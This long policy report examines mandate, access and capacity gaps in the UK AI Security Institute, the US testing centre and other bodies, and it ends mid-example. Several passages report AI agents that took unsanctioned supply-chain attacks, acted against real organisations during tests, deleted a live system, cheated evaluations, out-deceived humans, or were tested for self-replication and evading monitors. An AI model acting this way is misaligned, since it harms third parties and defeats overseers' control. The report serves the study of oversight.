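# Gaps in the Mandates of Government Bodies That Monitor AI Risk

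## How a mandate can leave a risk unwatched

Governments monitor advanced AI through three broad kinds of public body. Safety institutes test AI models, sectoral regulators supervise an industry or a kind of product, and assessment bodies judge threats and warn ministers. Each body's job is set out in a published text, such as a law, an executive order or a ministerial statement. Some risks from AI appear in none of these texts. Others do appear, but the body responsible lacks the means to examine them or has never done so.

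### Three kinds of body

A safety institute is a state technical body that usually has no power to compel or punish anyone. The UK founded the first in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave its mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its more modest tasks were to run tests, do research, and pass information between companies and governments on a voluntary basis. Ministers said the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model.

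Sectoral regulators have legal powers, but only over their own industry or product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, authorises medical devices. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), a comparison of six arrangements for governing AI, reports that by early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI or machine learning, about three quarters of them in radiology. If a device turns out to be dangerous, the FDA can issue a recall, require a new label or withdraw permission to sell it. AISI has none of these powers. The EU AI Office has features of both kinds of body, since it evaluates models as an institute does and can also fine their developers.

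An assessment body depends on what others tell it, because it neither tests models nor supervises companies. In the UK, for example, officials in the Cabinet Office compile the National Risk Register, a public list of emergencies that could hit the country. The UK government planned in 2023 for its new institute to feed findings to a Central AI Risk Function in the science ministry, and through it to the rest of government. This arrangement is sensible, but a gap in one body's work can spread to another's, because the people who write the warnings have less information about a risk that the testers never examine.

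### The international network

Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and Australia have safety institutes too, and India announced one in January 2025. On 8 June 2026, Germany decided to create its own. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes a "virtual" body with no regulatory role that starts out with staff and expertise from the federal cybersecurity office and the federal network regulator.

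The International Network of AI Safety Institutes dates from November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with the UK as coordinator. The UK government announced the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

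Its members have run joint tests, but the network now works mainly on agreeing how to test. They met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed a first guide to good practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for outside evaluators and covers tests that software can grade, mostly tests of what a model can do. It leaves out AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools), attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do something, and propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a given way). Agents and propensity are the omissions that matter most to anyone worried about AI escaping human control. The members intend to take up agents next.

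Governments also use the network to pursue their own interests. NIST (2026), the parent agency of the US testing centre, promised that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. Some governments want something stronger. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. In November, nine heads of state and government and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), but the US did not. The declaration was milder on testing and oversight, recognising the network's role in making test methods and results easier to compare.

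### Mandates, access and capacity

A body's mandate is the published text that sets out its tasks. Its work programme is what it actually studies or supervises, as shown in its reports and plans, and this can be wider or narrower than the mandate. Its powers are what it can legally make others do, such as hand over documents or stop selling a product. Its access is what it can examine in practice, such as the model or the company's data and premises. A body can have access by legal right or by the company's consent, which the company can withdraw.

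A body has a mandate gap when no text assigns it a risk, or when a text expressly excludes that risk. It has an access gap when it is assigned the risk but has no right to the model, data or premises it would need to see. It has a capacity gap when it has both the assignment and the access but lacks the staff, money or methods.

Access remains a problem for the institutes. In 2023, the UK government acknowledged that most tests of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and that outsiders could not verify the results. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about how to detect AI systems operating outside human control. They concluded that public sources can help, but that many of the most informative traces, such as internal logs and records of how a model behaves in use, are held privately.

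The French institute has published advice for evaluators who are short of time, computing power and expertise. According to the AI Security Institute, it recommends starting with light tests to find out whether there is anything to pursue. That is probably the right way to ration effort, but a danger that light tests miss may never get a closer look.

The distinction matters because a mandate gap needs a new text, an access gap needs a legal right or a willing company, and a capacity gap needs money, people or research. Some evidence suggests that countries find it easier to write the texts than to secure access or build capacity. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which the Beijing-based World Internet Conference produced with Chinese and foreign experts, rated the readiness of 24 countries. More than half had fairly stable laws, policies and ethical rules, but fewer than 30% had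 stable arrangements for reporting incidents, and about a fifth had the capacity to limit risks and control deployment.

### The risks in question

Seven classes of risk come up repeatedly in debates about who should be watching AI:

- Misuse for cyber, biological or chemical attack. A criminal with little training uses a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and write the code that exploits it.
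- Loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of those responsible for them in ways that people cannot readily stop or reverse. An agent copies itself to outside servers and keeps running after its developer tries to shut it down.
- AI that speeds up AI research. A company's model does most of the work of designing its successor, and new abilities arrive faster than outside testers can study them.
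- Dependence on chatbots and manipulation by them. A lonely teenager confides only in a companion chatbot, which keeps the conversation going by running down the teenager's friends.
- Interaction among many AI systems. Pricing agents at rival shops settle on high prices, though nobody told any of them to collude.
- Economic and financial disruption. Several banks run core services on one supplier's model, and a fault there stops them all on the same morning.
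- Misuse by governments and concentration of power. An interior ministry uses AI to read everyone's messages and draw up a list of its critics.

A politician can warn of a risk without assigning anyone to monitor it. In her foreword to the 2023 founding document, the UK technology secretary warned that AI could disrupt labour markets and put unaccountable power in the hands of a few. The government then listed four areas for early tests: misuse, harms to society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The list included manipulation and the use of AI to build more powerful AI, but not job losses or the concentration of power. The government expected the list to grow.

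### Six ways to leave a risk out

The most obvious way a mandate can exclude a risk is by limiting the subjects it covers. According to Pralle and colleagues, the German decision of June 2026 seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity. The ministry in charge has since promised a broader second phase but has not defined its scope. Proposals in the German debate would add loss of control, along with biological, chemical and nuclear risks. Until the scope is settled, a German official could argue in good faith either way about whether loss of control falls within the institute's mandate.

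Other texts limit their scope according to who uses the system. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so similar software can fall under the Act in a hospital and outside it in an army headquarters. Researchers also exclude military AI. The World Internet Conference left it out of its assessment, although it called military AI an important part of the subject.

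A mandate can also cover only one stage in a model's life. In a 2024 statement of intent agreed in Seoul, governments described the institutes' role as advancing safety for "commercially and publicly available AI systems", wording that Pralle and colleagues quote as an example of a narrow role. Read literally, it leaves out a model that a company uses only internally. A body that tests models only before release misses failures that arise later, when the model is in use. Bollinger and colleagues give an example from December 2025, when a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, given a routine bug to fix, deleted and rebuilt a live system and caused a 13-hour outage.

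A register of sudden emergencies over the next few years is poorly suited to harms that build up slowly. The World Internet Conference includes AI's effects on jobs, schooling and independent judgment among these harms. A register that requires a minimum likelihood is also poorly suited to catastrophes that officials consider very improbable, or whose probability nobody can estimate.

How much proof a body needs before it counts something as a risk may matter as much as any of these. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department told its testing centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". In 2023 the UK technology secretary had been more open to speculative ones, quoting the mathematician I.J. Good: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Employment figures from South Korea show why the standard matters. The country's central bank found that employment among people aged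 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and that 268,000 of those jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. The World Internet Conference notes that the bank could not separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as changes in hiring. These figures would give a body with a looser standard good reason to investigate, but a body that must show causation would have to set them aside.

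A regulator's powers usually cover only the industry that the law assigns to it. The FDA has authority over a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression, because that is a medical claim, but it may never review much the same chatbot sold as a friend to talk to. A similar problem arises in banking. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, found in 2025 that generative AI relies on a small number of suppliers for specialised chips, cloud services and pretrained models, with few alternatives. A bank supervisor's authority begins with banks, but the weakness may lie with one of these suppliers.

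### An invented example

Suppose a small country has a Model Testing Office, chartered to assess publicly available AI models for dangers to public safety. A company there is using an unreleased model to design the next one, and nobody outside the company knows how fast the work is going.

The risk is unassigned because the Office's charter covers only publicly available models, and this model is not publicly available. Hiring more engineers would not close this mandate gap. Parliament therefore strikes the words "publicly available" from the charter, which makes the risk the Office's responsibility.

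The company answers the Office's letters politely and sends a two-page summary. This is an access gap, because the Office has no right to read the logs or question the researchers. Parliament passes another law to grant it a right of inspection.

Over the next two years, the Office publishes nine reports, all about cyberattacks. If its six engineers had no time to study the speed of AI research, or if nobody knows how to measure it, the Office has a capacity gap. If it had the people and the methods but preferred other work, the problem is its priorities, and nobody could tell that from the charter alone.

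Conversely, a body can monitor a risk that its mandate doesn't require it to monitor. Under the original charter, the Office might have studied the unreleased model anyway, with the company's help, but a new director could have ended the project without breaking any rule.

### What published documents cannot show

These tests rely on public documents, and governments do not publish everything. The UK government argued in 2023 that only governments can run tests on national security questions, because they require "very sensitive knowledge". The signatories of the Paris Declaration agreed to publish only the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold details of cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear tests that could help an attacker, according to the AI Security Institute. An institute may therefore be studying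 a risk in secret even if that risk never appears in its reports.

When no public mandate mentions a risk, how strongly that suggests a gap depends on the risk. Governments have reasons to hide work on cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI. They have much less reason to hide work on companion chatbots, and a regulator that wants companies to follow its rules has to tell them what the rules are. An express exclusion is stronger evidence than the lack of any mention, because it establishes that the body in question does not have the job, though a secret body might.

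## The UK AI Security Institute after its change of name

No law sets out what the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) must do. Its public mandate consists of a policy paper from November 2023 and two texts that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, issued on 24 February 2025. Kyle had announced the new name ten days earlier at the Munich Security Conference. Ministers wrote this mandate without needing a vote in Parliament, so Kyle could remove a subject from it by letter.

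### What Kyle removed and what he kept

In 2023 the UK government defined AI safety broadly, to include "physical, psychological, social, or economic harms". One of the four areas for early tests was harms to society, under which the government listed privacy, psychological effects, manipulation, trust in institutions, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The government also suggested that the institute might develop ways to find bias in training data.

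Kyle withdrew the part of the institute's mandate that covered bias. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology, Kyle (2025) wrote that the renamed body would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament on the same day, Kyle (2025) put it more mildly, saying that the team's work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination".

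Neither sentence is a ban, so a researcher could still look at bias in the course of other work. The words "issues such as" leave it unclear what else Kyle meant to exclude. Neither text includes privacy or manipulation, which were both on the 2023 list.

Kyle kept chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks in the institute's remit. He gave new prominence to fraud and child sexual abuse, which the 2023 paper doesn't mention, and set up a criminal misuse team to study such crimes with the Home Office. The team's subjects include AI-made images of child sexual abuse, according to Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*. Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Loss of control remained in the remit, though he never used the phrase. He cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert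 review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility that risks will come "from the models themselves".

In his statement, Kyle presented the change as continuity, writing that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". That was wrong about the mandate, because Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the institute, had promised that it would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. It was closer to the truth about the institute's work. Between February 2024 and the renaming, the institute announced on its blog tests of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, of agents and of safeguards, and a study of whether people want AI to be more human-like. It announced no study of bias, so Kyle seems to have removed a subject that the institute had hardly started on.

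### Who looks at bias instead

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, objected as soon as Kyle announced the change. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes him as "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. He feared that a range of harms to people and society would go unaddressed, and found it unclear whether the government still had a plan for them. Pointing to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, he warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact worried instead that the government would leave decisions about training data to the most powerful internet platforms.

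At the time, Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". He came closest to an answer ten days later, when he said in the letter and the statement that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere. He named two pieces of work. The first, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, supports the development of "socio-technical solutions to bias and discrimination", meaning remedies that address both social and technical causes. The second was the department's work on AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems are safe and do what their makers promise.

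Neither support for remedies nor AI assurance replaces what the institute gave up. A scheme that supports remedies doesn't require anyone to measure how biased the newest models are. Assurance comes closer, because assurance firms do examine AI systems. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) cites a 2024 government study that counted 524 firms in the UK assurance market, together employing more than 12,500 people. But developers can choose not to hire them. *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten critical gaps in the UK's arrangements.

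The Challenge had no visible part in the AI plans that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that month. The announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), does not mention bias. Existing regulators may still act on a biased system in their own fields, under what the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* calls a "context-based" approach. But neither of Kyle's texts assigns anyone to test frontier models for bias, so Birtwistle was right about that gap. His fear about the wider range of social harms has not come true so far.

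### Six subjects, and a test with two wordings

The AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda*, its first agenda under the new name, in May 2025. It covers six subjects: cyber misuse, dual-use science (mainly chemistry and biology that an attacker could use), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The last two have no counterpart in Kyle's letter or statement. None of the six is about misuse by governments or the concentration of power.

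The institute's agenda is inconsistent about whether a risk must threaten national security to fall within the programme. One passage gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm "or" threaten national security, while another describes the institute's subjects as risks that could cause such harm "and" threaten national security. Lonely people's attachment to chatbots could qualify under the first wording but would be hard to justify under the second. In practice the institute has followed the first, broader wording.

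The criminal misuse team's early work shows what the narrower "security" label covers. The team and other government experts wrote a large set of requests for help with crime, some openly harmful and some ambiguous, including one for advice on embezzling from an employer without alerting the auditors. They gave the requests to a range of models and had another model grade each answer as a refusal, an unsubstantial reply or substantial help. This method measures a model's willingness to help better than it measures danger, since a model can comply and still give advice that is useless to a criminal. The institute acknowledged that these first tests covered only text and single requests, and planned to compare people using AI with people using an ordinary internet search.

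### Tests for loss of control

The AI Security Institute built RepliBench, a set of 50 tasks that test the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one task, a model has to smuggle out a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) while doing a legitimate job, without a second model noticing. The institute reported results for the five best performers in the third quarter of 2025. These models did best at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep access to them.

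The institute cautioned that even a perfect score would not mean that a model could replicate itself outside the test or that it would try. The results are also more than a year old. In 2026 the institute found that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, so models may no longer be weak at the later steps.

Other tests examine what models tend to do. In April 2026 the institute described how it tests whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software or services the victim relies on.

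During a routine cyber evaluation by the institute in 2026, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute disclosed the incident, tightened the security of its tests, and in October published an analysis of why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack. Causing such an incident is awkward for a safety body, but it gave the institute direct evidence about loss of control. Such evidence is hard to get from simulations because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

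The institute also funds outside research through the Alignment Project, a fund it runs with partners. In February 2026 the fund chose its first 60 projects, and its total funding reached £27 million.

On 29 November 2026, the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about this risk in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). He read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, and the transcript appears in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. Though "highly uncertain", they believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*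 (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that these would work on more powerful systems. The use of AI to build more powerful AI is now central to the institute's advice, whereas the 2023 paper had suggested only that its tests "may" track it.

### Persuasion and attachment

The institute's human influence team studies how AI changes what people think, feel and do. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen told an audience of AI safety researchers that the team had run experiments with a total of nearly 100,000 participants. The team divides influence into three abilities: deception (deliberately misinforming a user), persuasion (convincing a user to believe or do something), and relationship-seeking (encouraging a user to treat the system as a social partner).

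One study of deception uses a game in which a detective tries to work out another player's gender through an open-ended text conversation. The other player is told either to tell the truth or to lie. People and chatbots take both roles over repeated rounds, so the researchers can compare how well each lies and detects lies. Gausen reported that AI systems beat humans at deception, and that frontier models showed gains in persuasion of 12 to 16 percentage points. The team published its large experiments on persuasion in *Science* in December 2025, and has also studied what happens when voters ask chatbots for political information.

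This research has a security purpose. Gausen argued that a system's influence over people can contribute to other risks, including the theft of model weights and loss of control. An AI system that can't breach a company's defences might persuade an employee to give it access. On that argument, research on persuasion belongs in a security institute even if the government has no interest in chatbots themselves.

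The work on attachment is harder to classify as security research. Gausen described studies that followed users over time and found a pattern resembling addiction, in which people sought more companionship from AI while enjoying it less. Moderately relationship-seeking systems produced the strongest attachment, so a regulator that looked only for the most relationship-seeking chatbots might miss them. Emotional conversations with AI brought no lasting psychological or social benefit.

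The institute published further evidence in December 2025 in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first general survey of the field. One in three people used AI for emotional support, according to Tech World BD's *One in three use AI for emotional support*. When companion chatbots went down, some users described "symptoms of withdrawal", including anxiety, poor sleep and neglected responsibilities. These are users' own words, not diagnoses, and the most attached users are the most likely to complain about an outage. Still, the complaints give a regulator something specific to investigate, which matters because UK online safety law was not written with companion chatbots in mind.

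### Watching how people use AI

In July 2025 the institute described a new societal resilience team, whose job includes "monitoring the deployment of frontier AI systems". The team chose four priorities, set out in the AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted*:

- overreliance on AI for critical decisions, such as running an energy grid
- emotional dependence, especially among young and vulnerable people
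- fraud and other crime
- financial instability caused by AI agents whose decisions affect one another.

The team was also interested in jobs, education, healthcare and justice. Its methods include interviews, field observation, experiments with users and automated collection of public data. In 2026 the institute published an analysis of what tasks AI agents were doing, based on 177,000 tools built for them. It also ran a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI speeds up common office tasks. In October 2024 it had invited outside researchers to apply for up to £200,000 each to study systemic risks, and by April 2025 it had chosen 20 projects.

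All this goes well beyond a narrow reading of "security", but it's a small part of what the institute publishes. Of some 40 posts on its blog between January and late October 2026, at least ten are mainly about cyberattack or defence, and about four cover how people use AI or how it affects them. Blog posts are a crude measure and give little indication of how the institute divides its staff or budget. The institute also withholds some of its security work, so security's true share may be larger than the posts suggest.

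Kyle's two texts also do not oblige the institute to continue its work on attachment or jobs. The 2023 paper offers some justification for that work, since it lists psychological effects and defines safety to include economic harm, but the government's website now labels the paper a publication of the Sunak government.

### Do safety institutes ignore systems already in use?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who work for the AI auditing organisation Eticas, make the sweeping claim that safety institutes look only at frontier models and future dangers, and that "their mandates include no post-deployment monitoring". Many people hold some version of this view. Rost, for instance, classifies AISI as an arrangement for "pre-deployment evaluation".

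The UK institute's mandate includes monitoring AI systems after release. In 2023 the government planned to test the systems' effects on society before and after release, using usage data and incident reports. It also wanted the institute to help create a way for the public to report harms from systems in use. The institute's 2025 agenda includes testing after release, and the stated task of its societal resilience team is to monitor deployment.

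The auditors' argument is stronger if "systems in use" means particular systems that make decisions about people, like those in their own cases. Eticas audited a model that a Latin American government used to score 3.9 million children for risk, based on 280 variables from official records, and found that in practice it worked as a poverty detector. AISI has announced no similar audit of whether a particular system treats the people it scores fairly. It studies how people use general-purpose models across society.

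The 2023 paper allowed for such audits, since it included narrow AI systems with a high potential for harm in the institute's scope and listed discrimination as a subject. A model for scoring children would have met both criteria. When Kyle removed bias from the institute's focus, he removed the most obvious reason to examine such a model. The auditors' complaint therefore fits the institute better in 2025 than in 2023, though for a different reason from the one they give.

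The institute also has limited access to data for monitoring AI systems after release. It can collect public data and survey users, but the records of what people ask chatbots, and of what goes wrong, belong to the companies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in November 2026 that the UK had no mandatory reporting of AI incidents.

### Access by consent

The institute's access to unreleased models is also voluntary. According to the founding paper, leading companies had promised early access to the taskforce that preceded the institute, and the government would seek the same for the institute. Companies have since given it a good deal of access. With its American counterpart, it tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In 2025 it examined a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and in July 2026 it reported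 on attempts to defeat the monitors that AI companies use internally. It doesn't need a company's permission to examine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

The committee praised this work but explained that, because it relies on goodwill, a company can decline to show the institute a new model before release, leave an incident unreported, or release a model that the institute considers dangerous. According to the committee, the UK has "no legislative framework" for frontier AI in any useful sense. The ten gaps it identified include the lack of statutory powers to obtain access to models and to halt deployment. The committee recommended laws aimed at known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention, among other measures.

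Ministers have resisted a bill on frontier AI. In autumn 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material in the UK risks a lawsuit from the owners, but is unlikely to be committing a crime. Even if Narayan were right, copyright law gives AISI no right to examine a model that a company has trained abroad and sells in Britain.

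The legislation ministers have promised is about cybersecurity. Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the government announced a package of AI security measures in October 2026, including changes to legislation and a new approach to incident response. Five weeks later the committee still found no framework for frontier AI. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Burnham's office named on 30 November, would require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and bring data centres under cybersecurity rules. The office announced no new power for AISI to inspect models.

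Burnham did offer money and four principles. The Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. That could ease a shortage of capacity, depending on how much reaches the institute. One of the principles is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and Burnham suggested to MPs that the experts might work inside the companies. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, asked whether the companies would agree to this, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham answered that people in the industry had told him intervention was needed. For now, he has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help, but they remain free to refuse.

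## US testing of models for national security risks

AISI's American counterpart, which began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, has also dropped "safety" from its name. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus to national security and foreign AI. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after President Trump told federal agencies in September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre is part of NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department, and like AISI it can't make a company do anything.

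Until spring 2026, CAISI was the federal government's main body for testing AI models. Then a new model from Anthropic alarmed officials in Washington, and President Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA), a military intelligence agency, the job of deciding which models need special treatment. Officially, the NSA bases this decision on how well a model can hack.

### CAISSI's mission, clause by clause

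NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks. CAISSI is "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI systems and for research on securing them. The word "commercial" excludes systems that the armed forces build for themselves. CAISSI also writes guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and helps companies develop voluntary standards.

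CAISI's agreements with developers are also voluntary, so, like AISI, it can test models before release only if developers agree to share them. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the centre early versions of their models for assessment before public release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

CAISI works on testing methods with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies, but it leads only "unclassified evaluations". Other agencies have to lead tests that depend on classified data. This limit may explain why CAISI's mission statement names biosecurity and chemical weapons but not nuclear weapons.

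Two clauses of CAISI's mandate deal with foreign rivals. Under the first, CAISI assesses the capabilities of American and "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition. Under the second, it looks for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). The second clause would cover a Chinese chatbot that slipped propaganda into its answers, but not an American chatbot that manipulated its users for profit.

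CAISI tests AI models for danger, but it also represents US interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and works for American "dominance" of international standards. If its testers found that an American model was dangerous, foreign regulators could use the finding to justify the rules that CAISI is supposed to oppose. This gives CAISI a reason to keep an unwelcome result quiet, though it doesn't prove that CAISI has softened any.

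### What "demonstrable" allows

In its national security tests, CAISI "will focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Evaluators can test for all of these directly. They can give a model software with a known flaw and see whether it breaks in, or ask it to correct a faulty chemical procedure and have a chemist grade the answer. Job losses and the concentration of power are much harder to test for, because they depend on how millions of people and institutions respond.

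CAISI's mission refers to "demonstrable" risks. A risk can be demonstrable before anyone has demonstrated it, so CAISI may run the first test that shows a danger to be real. The mission's list of risks is also open-ended, because it is introduced with "such as". But the mission text sets no standard of proof, so it is unclear whether a simulation is enough or a model has to harm somebody first.

The mandate leaves much to the discretion of the centre's director, including whether to study loss of control. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems during testing. Under the mandate, the director could treat these incidents as sufficient demonstration of the risk, or could decline to study it and cite Irregular, the company that ran the test in Meta's case. Irregular blamed a misconfigured test environment and stressed that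 the model had not escaped from a sandbox, meaning a sealed-off computer, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

The restriction to demonstrable risks applies only to the national security tests. The clause on American and adversary capabilities has no such limit, so it would cover a study of how well models do AI research. The text does not prohibit CAISI from studying that subject or loss of control, but it does not require CAISI to do so.

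### What the centre has worked on

With one exception, CAISI's published work follows its mandate fairly closely. For example, its assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026, clearly falls under the clauses on adversaries. The model's weights were already public, so the assessment could warn users and inform policy, but it couldn't lead to a safer release.

The exception is the centre's research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations. An agent cheats when it passes without doing the task as intended, for instance by finding the answer online. Cheating is not among the three risks in the mission text, and the centre says it wants accurate scores, which fits its task of improving measurement. But a model that cheats is acting against the wishes of the people testing it, so the research is relevant to loss of control, even though CAISI has no explicit instruction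 to study that.

In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of models used in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the centre.

CAISI's budget limits how much of its mandate it can carry out. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put the centre's 2026 budget at about $15 million, part of it a loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimated that carrying out all the tasks in Lutnick's announcement and the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan would cost at least $84 million a year. With $26 million, the centre could run basic tests and write baseline standards but would have to drop many secondary tasks. The president requested $27 million for 2027, close to the cost of that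 reduced programme.

The mandate explicitly assigns backdoors to CAISSI, but IFP calls the design of tests for them an open research problem. This capacity gap comes from a lack of methods as well as staff, so more money would not fully close it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to IFP, it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 marked a significant jump in models' ability to carry out large-scale cyberattacks on their own. Officials had heard warnings for more than a year that AI was approaching this point, but IFP says they were still largely unprepared. In the days after the release, the White House hurriedly set up a multi-agency task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank heads to an impromptu meeting.

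Some federal agencies received access to Mythos and others did not. According to IFP, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access weeks after the release. IFP wants a larger budget for CAISI, so it has a reason to emphasize the confusion. But if its account is right, this is a clear example of an access gap, because CISA was undisputedly responsible for responding to such a tool and had to prepare without being able to try it.

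Within two months the administration had a new policy, an AI executive order that Trump signed on June 2. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that the White House had invited AI executives to watch him sign a nearly identical draft in late May, then abruptly postponed the signing.

### The order of June 2, 2026

Most of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns cyber defence. It includes a clearinghouse where companies and officials pool the software flaws they find, and instructions to federal prosecutors to pursue people who hack with AI. The review of new AI models takes up one section and works like this:

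1. Officials from the Treasury, the NSA and CISA build a classified benchmark for models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. Trump gave them 60 days, until August 1.
2. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether its model passes the threshold. The model may still be under development.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others. A model that passes becomes a "covered frontier model".
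4. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose these partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

A developer can decline the review at any point. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence or permit for new models, and it contains no procedure for responding if the government finds something alarming during the 30 days. The review is also scheduled around a model's release date, so a model that a company doesn't plan to release has no scheduled review.

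The order partly fixes CISA's problem. Its director now has a formal role in the decision, and CISA is supposed to help other agencies, states, rural hospitals and community banks get covered models "where appropriate". But CISA still has no right to see a model that a developer doesn't want to share.

The order does not mention CAISI. The Commerce Department, through NIST's director, advises on the design of the process, but the NSA's director does not have to consult it about the designation. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, thought it significant that Trump had chosen an intelligence agency over a civilian one such as NIST. It pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the secret criteria, and that the public gets no chance to comment on them. Secrecy is a reasonable precaution because a developer could train its model to score just below a published threshold,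 but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible.

### A model that would not qualify

Suppose a company builds Linnaeus, a model for biologists. It can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, but it writes poor code and fails all but the easiest hacking tasks. The company asks the government to assess the model.

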